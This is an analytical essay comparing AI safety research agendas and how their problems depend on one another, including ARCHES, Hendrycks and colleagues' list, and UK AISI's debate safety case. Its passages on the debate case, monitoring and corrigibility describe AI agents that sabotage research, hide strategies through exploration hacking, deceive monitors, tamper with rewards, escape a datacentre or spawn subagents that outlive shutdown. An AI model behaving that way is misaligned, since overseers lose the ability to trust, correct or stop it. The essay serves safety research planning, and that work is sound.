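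In this case, the breakthrough has helped later research and harmed later users. Critch and Krueger recommend distinguishing *research benefits* from *deployment benefits*. Research in an early cell can reasonably be expected to help research in a later one, but releasing its results too soon can make matters worse in the later setting. Their example of harmful interaction is the 2010 Flash Crash, which involved trading systems that served competing owners.

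Single/single solutions can also create false confidence. For example, turning a system off when it goes wrong is a good plan for a simple machine, but it may be politically impossible if the system runs a country's food distribution.

Institutions might cope with all this without any technical preparation. Critch and Krueger note that countries agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But they also cite the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun, and an enormous number of people died as a result. They do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they think it wise to work out the problems of multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world needs the answers, because nobody can learn from a mistake that causes human extinction.

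This makes the lattice easy to misuse. The arrows give a reason to start research with one person and one system, but also to have multi/multi research well under way before anyone releases a powerful single/single product. A funder who finished each cell before starting the next would leave the longest possible gap between single/single and multi/multi research. Experiments are needed to determine how much research on single systems helps with groups of them.

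### What Critch and Krueger do not claim

The lattice does not rank research directions. A direction may help many others and still be a poor choice for the next grant if plenty of people already work on it or if its results are easy to misuse. The arrows don't show how large a benefit is or how much it would cost to achieve.

Critch and Krueger also do not guarantee that any of the directions, which they chose from varied areas of AI research, will make humanity safer. They included directions with possible harmful side effects, because excluding them would have left "a very empty document", and they discuss the side effects of each one. They warn that the reasons for pursuing some directions may conflict with the reasons for pursuing others. On his web page for ARCHES, Critch calls it "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

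### Links without an order

Other maps of the field connect problems without showing which comes first. The 2018 figure by Everitt and colleagues shows where the agendas of different organisations overlap. It draws on published agendas from groups including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For three academic groups, Everitt and colleagues inferred the agendas from recent papers.

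Their accompanying text sorts the main problems into seven clusters and is a useful guide to vocabulary. It explains, for example, that MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" corresponds to DeepMind's self-modification problem, so a student who knows one term can find research published under the other. It also shows which topics each organization covers. Only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to include the effects of advanced AI on society.

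But the clusters do not show the student where to begin. The 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues lists several less obvious problems separately, including *subagents*, which are helpers that an AI system creates to assist with its task. These helpers may keep running after operators shut down the original system. In the ARCHES lattice, this difficulty would belong under single/multi control, which comes after research on shutting down one system, so the student would know to study that research first.

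Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, took their links from data. They searched two databases of academic publications in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers. They then used a program to graph the terms that appear in the titles and abstracts of at least ten papers. The graph joins two terms if they occur in the same title or abstract, and repeating a term within a paper makes no difference.

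Four clusters emerged. One concerns people and society, with terms related to trust and accountability. The others are safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (in which a model learns from labelled examples), and adversarial attacks and defences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see these clusters as continuing older engineering traditions, such as control theory and reliability engineering.

This method's links do not depend on anyone's theory of how the field fits together, but they cannot show which way a dependency runs. If "noise" and "robustness" occur together in 40 abstracts, the count does not show which problem helps with the other. The method also misses dependencies that nobody has studied, where a prerequisite graph would be most useful. If no one has written about how shutting down one AI system affects the rest, the relevant terms will not share an abstract, and the graph will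 not connect them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left most preprints and all forum posts out of their sample, though much of the field's discussion takes place there.

### Working backwards from a safety argument

A more recent way to find prerequisites works backward from the desired conclusion. A *safety case* is a developer's step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explained how his team at the UK's AI Security Institute uses such arguments to plan research. The team starts with the claim that a model is safe to use, asks what would have to be true for that to hold, and repeats the question until it reaches concrete research problems.

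The team's first detailed example concerns *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The hope is that honest answers will win even when the question is too hard for the judge to answer alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent, trained this way, that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it will sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

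The argument that this is safe needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, this fraction stays below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues draw the argument as a diagram. Each claim splits into smaller ones until the diagram reaches boxes for evidence. Other shapes mark *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Some evidence boxes are blank because the research is missing.

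The first claim, for example, requires that good debaters can exist on realistic computers, that training has settled down, and that it has settled on good play. The last of these is doubtful because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training will not reinforce it. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. To rule this out, a developer needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model has not left much better strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get one and called this "a major gap". They also assumed that exploration hacking is the main way for this part of the argument to fail, but they called that assumption "mostly a hunch" and left its evidence box blank.

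The second claim rests on a comparison with an imaginary debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end. Nobody could run such a debate in practice, so a real one has to reach nearly the same answers by following a single path. This fails if a dishonest debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. It may also fail if small errors in the debaters' probability estimates can change the final answer, and the box for evidence against that possibility is blank too.

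The third claim relies on continuing to train the agent while it works. The fourth involves some arithmetic, shown here with invented numbers. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it will take 2 bad actions on average. If sabotage requires 20, the company is probably safe, even if every error is as harmful as possible, as Buhl and colleagues assume to be cautious. But if the agent becomes capable enough to sabotage the research with 2 bad actions, the fourth claim fails even though the error rate has not changed.

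The arrows in this diagram show what is required, but only for this argument. Without an exploration guarantee, the case based on debate fails, but a developer might still show in another way that the system is safe, such as by studying the model's internal workings. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining several independent arguments so that the overall case can hold despite flaws in each.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify a finished system at the point of deployment. In industries such as aviation, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism, because Buhl and colleagues used it to plan research on a system that did not yet exist. But they identified three threats (sabotaged research, malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre)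 and worked through only the first for simplicity, so their list of prerequisites is incomplete even for the setting they chose.

### Bottlenecks and parallel work

When an argument needs every one of its claims, confidence in the argument can't exceed confidence in its weakest claim. Buhl and colleagues recommend stating the claims as probabilities in a real safety case. Suppose the four claims are independent, and a developer is 90% confident in three of them and 10% confident in the other. The developer's confidence in the whole argument is then 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%. If research raised confidence in the three strong claims to 99%, the total would only reach about 10%, but if it raised confidence in the weak claim to 90% instead, the total would reach about 66%.

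A category list with the same four entries would not show this, and it could easily lead researchers to improve the three strong claims because they already know how to work on those. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives this risk as a reason for mapping dependencies in its alignment team's May 2025 agenda. When researchers cannot tell which problem is most critical, they tend to choose problems that are theoretically attractive or easy to test and neglect others that matter more to the whole.

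A prerequisite graph can also show that some work is premature. An exploration guarantee is much less valuable if the debate game rewards the wrong answers, because a model that explores thoroughly will become very good at giving them. A laboratory that improves exploration before fixing the reward could end up with a worse system.

UK AISI writes that most of the open questions "do not depend on progress on other questions", so researchers can work on them in parallel even though the final argument needs all the answers. For example, interpretability specialists can look for ways to find "bad contexts", situations in which an apparently well-behaved model would behave badly, while debate researchers assume that a solution exists and design the rest of the system around it. Like a category list, the map gives many teams a reason to start at once, but it also shows each team what it can assume.

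If debate never works, the problems derived from it could lose their value. Pfau hopes that someone who replaced debate with another way of supervising advanced AI would arrive at many of the same problems. A reply to the online version of the agenda offers some support for this. The commenter did not expect debate to succeed, but was glad that the exercise had still led to problems whose solutions "would be broadly useful".

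The institute has since based a funding programme on its questions, the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Many of the programme's alignment questions are about debate and related methods. UK AISI wants to cover other areas in similar detail, and in the meantime it accepts proposals on problems not on its list.

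## Which prerequisites the category lists leave unsaid

UK AISI could diagram the prerequisites because its team had first chosen a method, debate. DeepMind's 2018 list and the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues are not based on a particular method, so readers have to look for prerequisites in the definitions and in passing remarks.

Several sentences in the 2021 paper link a problem in one category to a problem in another, though most are buried in the suggestions for future research. Readers have to infer the links between DeepMind's three areas from the definitions. CSET later summarised the same areas in a clause each and did not relate them to one another.

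### Assurance and what it checks

An engineer cannot check a system without knowing what counts as a fault. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates DeepMind's areas with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers reward it for collecting dirt, and it might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. An inspector who measured only the dirt collected would rate this robot highly. To notice the fault, the inspector would have to know that the dirt was supposed to stay in the bag, a requirement the designers forgot to specify.

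Six months after the 2018 post, other DeepMind researchers made this dependence explicit. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behaviour "inconsistent with the specification" and describes three ways to deal with bugs. Researchers can search for inputs that make a system violate the specification, train the system to satisfy it, or use formal verification to try to prove that no input in a given range violates it. The verification method looks for the largest possible violation of a property, so the property has to be specified first.

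But a very small specification is often enough. In one example, an image classifier is more than 99% confident that a picture shows a sloth. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, it is more than 99% confident that the picture shows a race car. To test for this kind of error, researchers only need to specify that tiny changes should not alter the label. They don't need to know what the classifier is for, let alone what people value.

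Specification is a prerequisite for assurance, but only property by property. A laboratory can't test for a property nobody has thought of, but it can test for those it has already stated while other researchers work on the rest. Kohli and colleagues list learning specifications as a direction for future work because correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, yet they still developed tests and proofs for simpler properties.

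Some assurance work needs even less. An off switch works whether or not anyone has written down the reasons for pressing it.

Assurance also helps with specification, because people discover a system's revealed specification by watching what it does. The vacuum cleaner's designers might think of the bag only after they see the robot puncture it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends having testers attack a specification to find loopholes before a system does.

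### Objectives that have to withstand an optimiser

The clearest requirement in the 2021 paper concerns proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a stand-in measure without achieving what people wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues write that systems encoding such measures "must become more robust to optimizers". This requirement links two of their categories, because it addresses an alignment problem through robustness.

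Suppose one neural network, the reward model, learns from human feedback to score essays, and a second network, the agent, learns to write essays that score well. The agent has an incentive to find any mistakes in the scoring, much as an attacker looks for images that a classifier gets wrong. High average accuracy won't prevent this. If the reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 possible essays correctly and gives the only perfect score to a worthless one, a researcher who checks 20 essays at random has a 98% chance of missing the mistake, but an agent that searches for the highest score will find it.

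The word "must" makes this a requiring arrow, but it applies only when there is a proxy and something optimises it hard enough to find its mistakes. It also matters whether people can keep correcting the proxy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the November 2018 DeepMind agenda, proposes as one defence that people keep giving feedback while the agent trains, so that they can spot an exploit and penalise it. A reward model that people update this way can start out less robust than one they freeze before training the agent.

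### Monitoring as a check on alignment

Hendrycks and colleagues also write that progress in monitoring "can help with proxy gaming". Their main example is a system that people reward whenever they approve of its output, which gives it a reason to deceive them. An anomaly detector might flag the deception or show operators when to stop the system. Research on honesty might make deception less likely. Other tools could check statements that would take a person too long to verify.

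This wording supports a helping arrow, but not the stronger claim that alignment requires monitoring. A training method might produce an aligned model in a laboratory with no monitoring. The laboratory would have no good reason to trust the result, though, because it couldn't tell whether the model was deceiving people.

The reward-modeling agenda treats these questions separately. It first explains how to train an agent, then lists five possible sources of evidence that could make people confident in the agent: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. Confidence requires some kind of check but may not require any particular one, so this is another case of alternatives that plain arrows cannot represent.

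Alignment probably helps monitoring too, because a misaligned model may try to fool its monitors. Hendrycks and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were monitoring them and "play dead" until the monitoring ended, and cars that Volkswagen designed to cheat on emissions tests. It follows from these examples that alignment research would make monitoring easier, though they don't draw that conclusion.

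### Eight dependencies

The table below collects these dependencies and three others from the 2021 paper. "Stated" means the list's authors make the connection, and "Inferred" means it follows from their definitions or examples.

| List | Progress on | Serves | Wording | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Specification | Assurance | None (a check needs something to check against) | Inferred | Requires, for each property |
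| 2018 | Assurance | Specification | None (behaviour reveals the actual specification) | Inferred | Helps |
| 2021 | Adversarial robustness | Proxy gaming, under alignment | "must become more robust to optimizers" | Stated | Requires, if a system optimises a fixed proxy hard |
| 2021 | Monitoring | Proxy gaming, under alignment | "can help with proxy gaming" | Stated | Helps |
| 2021 | Alignment | Monitoring | "skilled at obscuring their deception from monitors" | Inferred | Helps |
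| 2021 | Adversarial robustness | Anomaly detection, under monitoring | "deceive and bypass detectors, the systems will fail" | Stated | Requires, if attackers adapt |
| 2021 | Anomaly detection | Adversarial robustness | "could also try detecting adversarial anomalies" | Stated | Helps |
| 2021 | Anomaly detection | Cybersecurity, under systemic safety | "detecting suspicious cyberactivity" | Stated | Helps |

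DeepMind's list therefore leaves its prerequisites unstated, since both arrows are inferences. The 2021 paper states five of its six arrows, but someone who reads only the headings will miss them. An appendix also includes a simplified diagram of how risks, hazards and goals are connected, but few readers will begin there.

The table leaves out a prominent statement by Hendrycks and colleagues that achieving safety "requires research on all four problems, not just one". This makes each problem a prerequisite for the final goal but not for the other problems, so it doesn't imply an order among the four.

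*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act on their own, describes robustness as "often necessary but not sufficient for safety". The same distinction applies to this claim. A system with a good specification may still cause harm when its environment changes or a tool breaks. That is a reason to work on robustness too, but researchers can still write the specification first.

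### Cycles in the lists

Three pairs in the table form cycles: specification and assurance, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection, and alignment and monitoring. In each pair, at least one of the two arrows marks help that is useful but not required, so researchers can always start somewhere. For example, they can build an attack-resistant detector without waiting for the extra protection that detectors might give other systems.

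One category also contains a cycle. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that systems built to survive deliberate attacks may cope better with rare accidents. In an appendix, they add that preparing for rare events may come to help against attacks, because future attackers could create unusual events or strike during them. Neither problem has to be solved first, which may be one reason to put them under the same heading.

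Combining two lists reveals a more worrying cycle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that safety training, including training for robustness, "relies on a valid specification". But if a system learns its specification from human feedback, the 2021 paper implies that the learned specification must already be robust, so robustness and a valid specification each seem to require the other first.

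The circularity mostly disappears when we separate the agent's robustness from the reward model's. The agent needs a valid specification of its whole task. The reward model has the narrower job of agreeing with people's judgements, and researchers can train and attack it before using it to train the agent. Some circularity remains, because the agent may reach situations that nobody has judged. People can address this by continuing to give feedback as the agent learns, in which case work on the two systems proceeds together.

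The cycle between alignment and monitoring is harder to escape. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, doubts that tools for inspecting a model's inner workings would catch a model that was already trying to trick them. One of the proposals he examines depends on inspecting the model often enough during training to catch deception before the model learns to hide it. Another option is to verify a simpler property that would rule deception out. For example, a model that judges its outputs by a fixed standard, and not by their consequences, has no reason to deceive anyone to bring about an outcome. Both options make the task easier because the inspector doesn't have to catch a model that is already skilled at deception.

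### What a chosen plan reveals

Vishal Maini wrote DeepMind's list with Pedro Ortega and co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* two months later. The paper commits to one approach and is much more explicit than the list about what that approach needs.

In this approach, a reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent learns by trial and error how to achieve it. When a task is too hard for the user to judge alone, agents trained on simpler tasks help the user judge it. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for instance, these agents might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the user can score the novel.

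Maini and his co-authors say this rests on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. If it can't, the agent will pursue the wrong goal however well it learns. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If it isn't, the helpers' tasks will be as hard as the original task and the user will gain nothing from them.

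They support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They note as an exception that judging a yes-or-no answer may be as hard as answering the question, although asking for an explanation usually makes judging easier again.

Using helpers also raises the question of whether one agent's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next. If each agent in a chain of ten had an independent 5% chance of learning something seriously wrong, the whole chain would be sound only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Maini and his co-authors treat the question as open because some training methods might correct errors along the way. A list with separate entries for specification and robustness gives readers no reason to ask it.

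Choosing a plan can also merge problems. DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" treats side effects, interruptibility and absent supervisors as separate specification problems. The reward modeling agenda states that aligning an agent "requires solving all design specification problems", but its co-authors hope that one accurate enough reward model would solve them together. Under this plan, a better reward model may make a student's separate work on side effects unnecessary.

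Other prerequisites appear in neither list. The reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never been in, or the agent might have to send a disastrous email before it could learn not to. The agent might also tamper with the reward by changing the feedback, the code that calculates the reward, or the part of memory that stores it. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, but more secure software and hardware might, so computer security could be a prerequisite for alignment. The 2021 list includes cybersecurity for a different reason, which is that people might attack AI systems or use them to attack others.

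The agenda contains a small graph, a table that matches ten approaches to the five challenges they might address. It has 22 links, and each challenge has at least three approaches. If adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail) didn't work, for example, four other approaches to reward hacking would remain. The table therefore shows which approaches might help with each challenge, but it doesn't make any of them look indispensable.

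Finally, the agenda makes explicit that assurance depends on specification, which is only implicit in DeepMind's list. Maini and his co-authors write that when a system has learned its specification, a formal proof is "only as useful as this learned specification is accurate". They also warn that the agenda is not certain to achieve alignment. Its purpose is to identify the questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can work.

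### Whether a list would have to pick a plan

Someone defending category lists can reply that these prerequisites belong to reward modeling, and that a list that named them would have to endorse it. The alternatives that the agenda discusses give this reply some force:

- *Imitation learning* trains a system to copy experts. It has no reward model for an agent to exploit, but it needs suitable demonstrations and a system that behaves well in situations the experts never showed it.
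- *Debate* assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying. People also have to judge the debate accurately, even if the debaters are much more persuasive than they are.
- *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* treats training as a game in which a person and a system both serve the person's preferences. Its results depend on how good the system's initial guess about those preferences is.
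- *Myopic reinforcement learning* trains an agent to care only about its next reward. This weakens its incentive for long-term schemes, but the user has to work out which actions will pay off later.

A list that showed only the prerequisites for reward modeling would mislead someone working on imitation learning, who might wait for a robust reward model they will never use. Adding the prerequisites for every other method would soon make the list unreadable.

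An author can state a dependency without endorsing the method it applies to. For example, "If you optimise a learned proxy, make the proxy robust" helps people who use learned proxies and does no harm to anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote almost exactly this in their section on proxy gaming without turning their list into a plan, and they could have put the same sentence beside the heading.

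Some dependencies also appear in very different plans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. These approaches aim for strong quantitative guarantees, whereas reward modeling aims for a system people can trust more than current ones. Both kinds of work need a specification before they can verify anything.

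*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a category list that states dependencies. The more than 100 people from 11 countries who attended the conference behind it hardly share one plan for making AI safe, but the document still states that assurance "requires appropriate specification, validation, design, implementation and verification". This is partly true by definition, because the document uses "assurance" for the whole process of determining whether a system works as intended. The claim that safety training relies on a valid specification is more informative, since someone could start training with a bad specification and find out only later that the work was wasted.

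The 11 proposals Hubinger compares seem to provide even stronger evidence. He evaluates each one on four components he considers "necessary in any story" about building safe advanced AI with current methods. *Outer alignment* is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective, and *inner alignment* is whether training produces such a model. The other two components are whether the method is affordable and whether the resulting system is useful enough. Eight of the 11 titles include either transparency tools, for inspecting a model, or relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates the chance of a catastrophe and training reduces it. A ninth proposal uses transparency tools for periodic inspections.

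This count exaggerates the agreement. Hubinger described his own version of each proposal and made sure each included something for inner alignment, which earlier accounts had often neglected. He also considered only proposals based on current machine learning. The count is good evidence that he saw no way to do without some form of inspection, but not that nine research teams reached that conclusion independently.

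The defenders' reply therefore holds for prerequisites that come from a particular method, such as the need for honest debaters to have an advantage. But a list could include conditional statements and the few dependencies that most plans share, and still leave its readers free to choose a method.

A category list could also name the obstacles its authors already have in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues give value clarification and unintended consequences their lowest tractability rating. By their definition, this means a large research effort would not currently be very fruitful, possibly because of a conceptual bottleneck or because the work needs far more advanced AI. Readers can tell that something probably has to come first, but not what it is.

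### Problems with no known link

A list can include a problem even if nobody knows how it connects to the others. The best example in the 2021 paper is informed decision making, which includes forecasting tools for political leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues justify including it by comparison with nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that nearly caused catastrophe during the Cold War because of misunderstandings and political turmoil.

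None of the eight arrows in the table starts or ends at this problem. There may be a weak link from calibration, since forecasts are more useful when their probabilities are accurate. Better forecasts for a president would do little to make an image classifier robust or a reward model harder to exploit, and a researcher who worked backward from the claim that a particular model is aligned would probably never arrive at them. A graph would show the problem alone at the edge, or might omit it, while the list gives it a heading and research directions like every other problem.

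Committing to a plan can leave such problems out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* deals with one agent and one user, and sets aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. The paper acknowledges that these questions are important, but its method can proceed without the answers. The 2021 list includes a related question under value clarification, its entry on changing moral views.

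Hendrycks and colleagues also leave room for problems they haven't yet studied in detail. They suggest that systemic safety might later include auditing tools for regulators and ways of using machine learning to help people cooperate.

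## Whether the ARCHES diagram matches its own text

ARCHES shows its dependencies in a diagram, but like the 2021 list it leaves much of the detail to the text. The diagram's arrows connect cells, which can each hold up to five research directions. An arrow from single/single comprehension to single/single instruction doesn't show which of the five directions in the first cell would help with which of the three in the second.

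Critch and Krueger often answer that question in the text. The report was meant partly to explain the links between directions. In its announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety”* (2020), Critch's research centre, CHAI, describes ARCHES as an attempt to explain how 29 directions bear on existential risk "and how they interrelate".

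Most of the links appear under the heading "Instrumental motivation", where Critch and Krueger explain how progress on one direction could help with others. Only nine of the 29 directions have this heading. For five of those nine, it contains nearly the whole case for the direction, so there would be little reason to work on them if their links failed. Four of the five are human belief inference, human cognitive models, models of bounded rationality and self-indication uncertainty. For each of these, the entry on how the research might prevent a catastrophe only refers the reader to the instrumental motivations. The fifth, deference to humans, has no such entry.

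### Thirty-four arrows

These entries can form a second graph whose nodes are directions instead of cells. An arrow runs from the direction that has the entry to each direction that the entry lists as a beneficiary. Each pair counts once, however many reasons Critch and Krueger give and however strongly they word them. A passing mention of a direction in the explanation of a different link does not add an arrow.

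The rule gives 34 arrows. In the table, the numbers on the right are the directions that would benefit.

| Direction that helps | Arrow follows the lattice | Arrow stays in one cell | Cells have no order | Arrow runs backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Calibrated confidence reports | 10, 11, 17 | | | |
| 4 AI-assisted deliberation | 6, 17, 23 | | | |
| 5 Models of bounded rationality | 6, 8, 17, 26, 28, 29 | | | |
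| 7 Human belief inference | 11, 24 | 6 | | 4 |
| 8 Human cognitive models | 11, 24 | 6 | | 4 |
| 11 Deference to humans | 29 | 10 | 17 | |
| 12 Models of open-source equilibria | 29 | | 17 | |
| 19 Human-compatible ethics learning | 28 | | 24 | 6 |
| 20 Self-indication uncertainty | 28, 29 | 17 | 10, 11, 12 | |
| Total | 21 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, receives the most arrows, with six. In this approach, AI systems work in layers, like the staff of a company, and people answer the systems' questions at each level. People have time for only a few questions, so calibrated confidence reports would help a system choose which ones to ask. Even a small improvement over choosing at random would make better use of the overseer's time. AI-assisted deliberation would help the overseer think through an answer. Models of bounded rationality would help designers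 judge whether the overseer is capable enough to catch a system that looks for loopholes in her judgement.

The other three arrows into direction 17 concern the systems' relations with one another. A system that can defer to people can work within a chain of command. Research on open-source equilibria examines what happens when one party can inspect another's code, as an overseeing system might. Self-indication uncertainty is a system's awareness that it may be one of many copies, which could lead it to follow rules that would still work if every copy followed them.

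Preference learning, direction 6, comes next with five arrows. Critch and Krueger describe the problem as B(p) = b, where p is what a person wants, b is what the person does, and B is everything in the person's mind that turns wants into actions. A system that observes b needs to know a good deal about B to infer p.

Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. If the system assumes that she knows about the allergy, it must conclude either that the allergy has gone or that she wants to harm the patient. If it infers that she doesn't know, the prescription is consistent with wanting to cure him. Belief inference supplies this part of B. Cognitive models supply other parts, such as memory and attention, and models of bounded rationality show which mistakes a person might make simply because the problem was too hard.

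The number of arrows a direction receives does not measure its importance. In a later post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch rated preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety because he thought companies would mostly use it to sell products and advertisements. He rated interpretability 8 out of 10, though none of the 34 arrows in ARCHES connects to the closest direction, transparency and explainability.

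### Arrows against the drawn order

Two of the three backward arrows point to AI-assisted deliberation, in which a computer helps people reach decisions they would endorse on reflection. To decide when and how to help, the computer may need to infer what a person believes, and it would do this better with a good model of how people think. Critch and Krueger put deliberation under comprehension but belief inference and cognitive models under instruction, which comes later in the lattice.

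Instruction and comprehension both describe what people can do, not what systems can do. Research on helping systems understand people seems to belong under instruction, because a system that understands people is easier to instruct. It also helps with comprehension, because a system has to understand people to explain things to them.

The text therefore contains chains that cross between the two cells more than once. In one, models of bounded rationality (comprehension) help with cognitive models (instruction), which help with AI-assisted deliberation (comprehension), which helps with preference learning (instruction). No direction appears twice, so researchers could work through the chain in order, but not if they finished all the comprehension directions before starting on instruction.

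Critch and Krueger's own rule, which places each direction in the earliest relevant cell, would put belief inference and cognitive models under comprehension, because both contribute to a direction listed there. Moving the two directions changes the count as follows:

| | Follows the lattice | Stays in one cell | No order | Runs backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 21 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| With directions 7 and 8 under comprehension | 22 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

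The remaining backward arrow runs from ethics learning to preference learning. Ethics learning is the search for basic principles, such as loyalty or reciprocity, that would lead a system to treat people well. Such a principle might determine how much the system considers the preferences of the engineers who designed it and the public who tolerated it, as well as the customer who bought it. This is preference learning with many people. ARCHES lists preference learning only under one person and one system, again because of the rule about the earliest cell. If the arrow points to a later use of preference learning, it no longer runs backward.

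A defender of the diagram should use this reading sparingly. If any direction can stand for all of its later uses, a reader can explain away almost any backward arrow, and nothing in the text could count as evidence against the diagram.

The six links between cells with no order are harder to fix, and five of them join the same two cells. Deference and open-source equilibria (single/single control) help with hierarchical learning (single/multi instruction). Self-indication uncertainty (single/multi instruction) helps with corrigibility, deference and open-source equilibria (all single/single control). The diagram has no arrow between these cells because control comes after instruction but one system comes before several, so neither cell comes first. Critch and Krueger describe help in both directions, but a reader could easily take the missing arrow to mean that the two areas are barely related.

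### Links in other parts of the text

The number of links depends on which passages are included, because Critch and Krueger mention three more in passing. Cognitive models could help with transparency and with belief inference, and "may also prove essential" to modelling how committees deliberate. The link to transparency runs backward, since transparency falls under comprehension, an earlier category.

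ARCHES also names helpful directions under "Actionability", a heading for existing work and possible next steps. Counting the links there that are not in the earlier entries adds 18 arrows.

| Source of the arrows | Total | Follow the lattice | Stay in one cell | No order | Run backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Instrumental motivation" | 34 | 21 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| With passing mentions | 37 | 22 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
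| With "Actionability" as well | 55 | 32 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Transparency gains the most outgoing arrows under the wider count. It goes from none to five, which lead to interpretable machine language, interpretable reporting, ethics learning, committee privacy and shareable control. Its own entry doesn't list the directions that would benefit from it, so a reader has to find them in those directions' entries.

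All three new backward arrows point to formal verification. Critch and Krueger write that stating precisely what makes a system safe for society may need input from cognitive models, belief inference and rigorous coordination models (mathematical accounts of how several systems work together). The first two belong to instruction and the third to single/multi comprehension, but formal verification is in the first cell of the lattice.

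The wider count also reveals two cycles. Ethics learning could yield progress on preference learning and on resolving planning disagreements, which means finding plans that people with different beliefs or values can all accept. Under "Actionability", Critch and Krueger add that ethics learning might draw insights from both of those directions. Each pair therefore forms a loop:

- preference learning → ethics learning → preference learning
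- planning disagreements → ethics learning → planning disagreements

The lattice cannot show such loops, because every arrow leads to a later cell. These arrows are all helping arrows, so the loops don't stop anyone from starting. For instance, a principle of reciprocity might suggest a compromise between two owners of a system, and their reaction might show what was wrong with the principle. Critch and Krueger expect researchers to need "numerous rounds of discussion and revision" before they agree on what ideas like loyalty mean in technical terms, which fits a loop better than a single pass.

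Only these three directions are in any cycle, so a planner could still put the other 26 in an order that respects every arrow among them.

Even the wider count leaves out four directions: shutdown and handoff methods, relationship taxonomy and detection, purpose inheritance, and social contract learning. These may still be connected to the other directions. For example, Critch and Krueger discuss how shutdown methods for one system would carry over to many, but they do so outside the two headings that the count covers.

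### Help and requirement

Most of these links are plainly claims that one research direction helps another. Critch and Krueger begin six of the nine "Instrumental motivation" entries by saying what progress "could" do. They use "would" in the entries on AI-assisted deliberation and bounded rationality, and go straight to the list in the entry on calibrated confidence reports. However, six of the 34 links include some wording about need.

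| Link | Wording | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality → preference learning | "requires attributing certain failures in their behavior to limitations of their cognition" | Some account of people's limits is necessary, but perhaps not this one |
| Belief inference → AI-assisted deliberation | "may require AI systems to model human beliefs" | A possible requirement |
| Cognitive models → deference | "may require better models of human cognition" | A possible requirement, for methods that still work as systems become more intelligent |
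| Cognitive models → planning disagreements | "may need a working model of humans' cognitive capacities" | A possible requirement |
| Deference → corrigibility | "we will need AI systems" to seek out correction | The behaviour is necessary; the research "could help directly" |
| Self-indication uncertainty → corrigibility | "it remains an open question" | Unknown |

The arrow from deference to corrigibility shows how easy it is to confuse a claim about how a system must behave with a claim about what research is needed. Critch and Krueger are confident that a system will have to seek out correction to remain corrigible. They are less confident that theories and training methods for deference are the way to achieve this. Deference research is a prerequisite for corrigibility only if no other research can produce that behaviour.

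The open question about self-indication uncertainty could matter most to a plan. Suppose a system thinks it might be in a test and will get to pursue its real objective only if it passes. It then has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because refusing would keep it in the laboratory. Critch and Krueger say that corrigibility may require some uncertainty of this kind, but that nobody knows whether it does.

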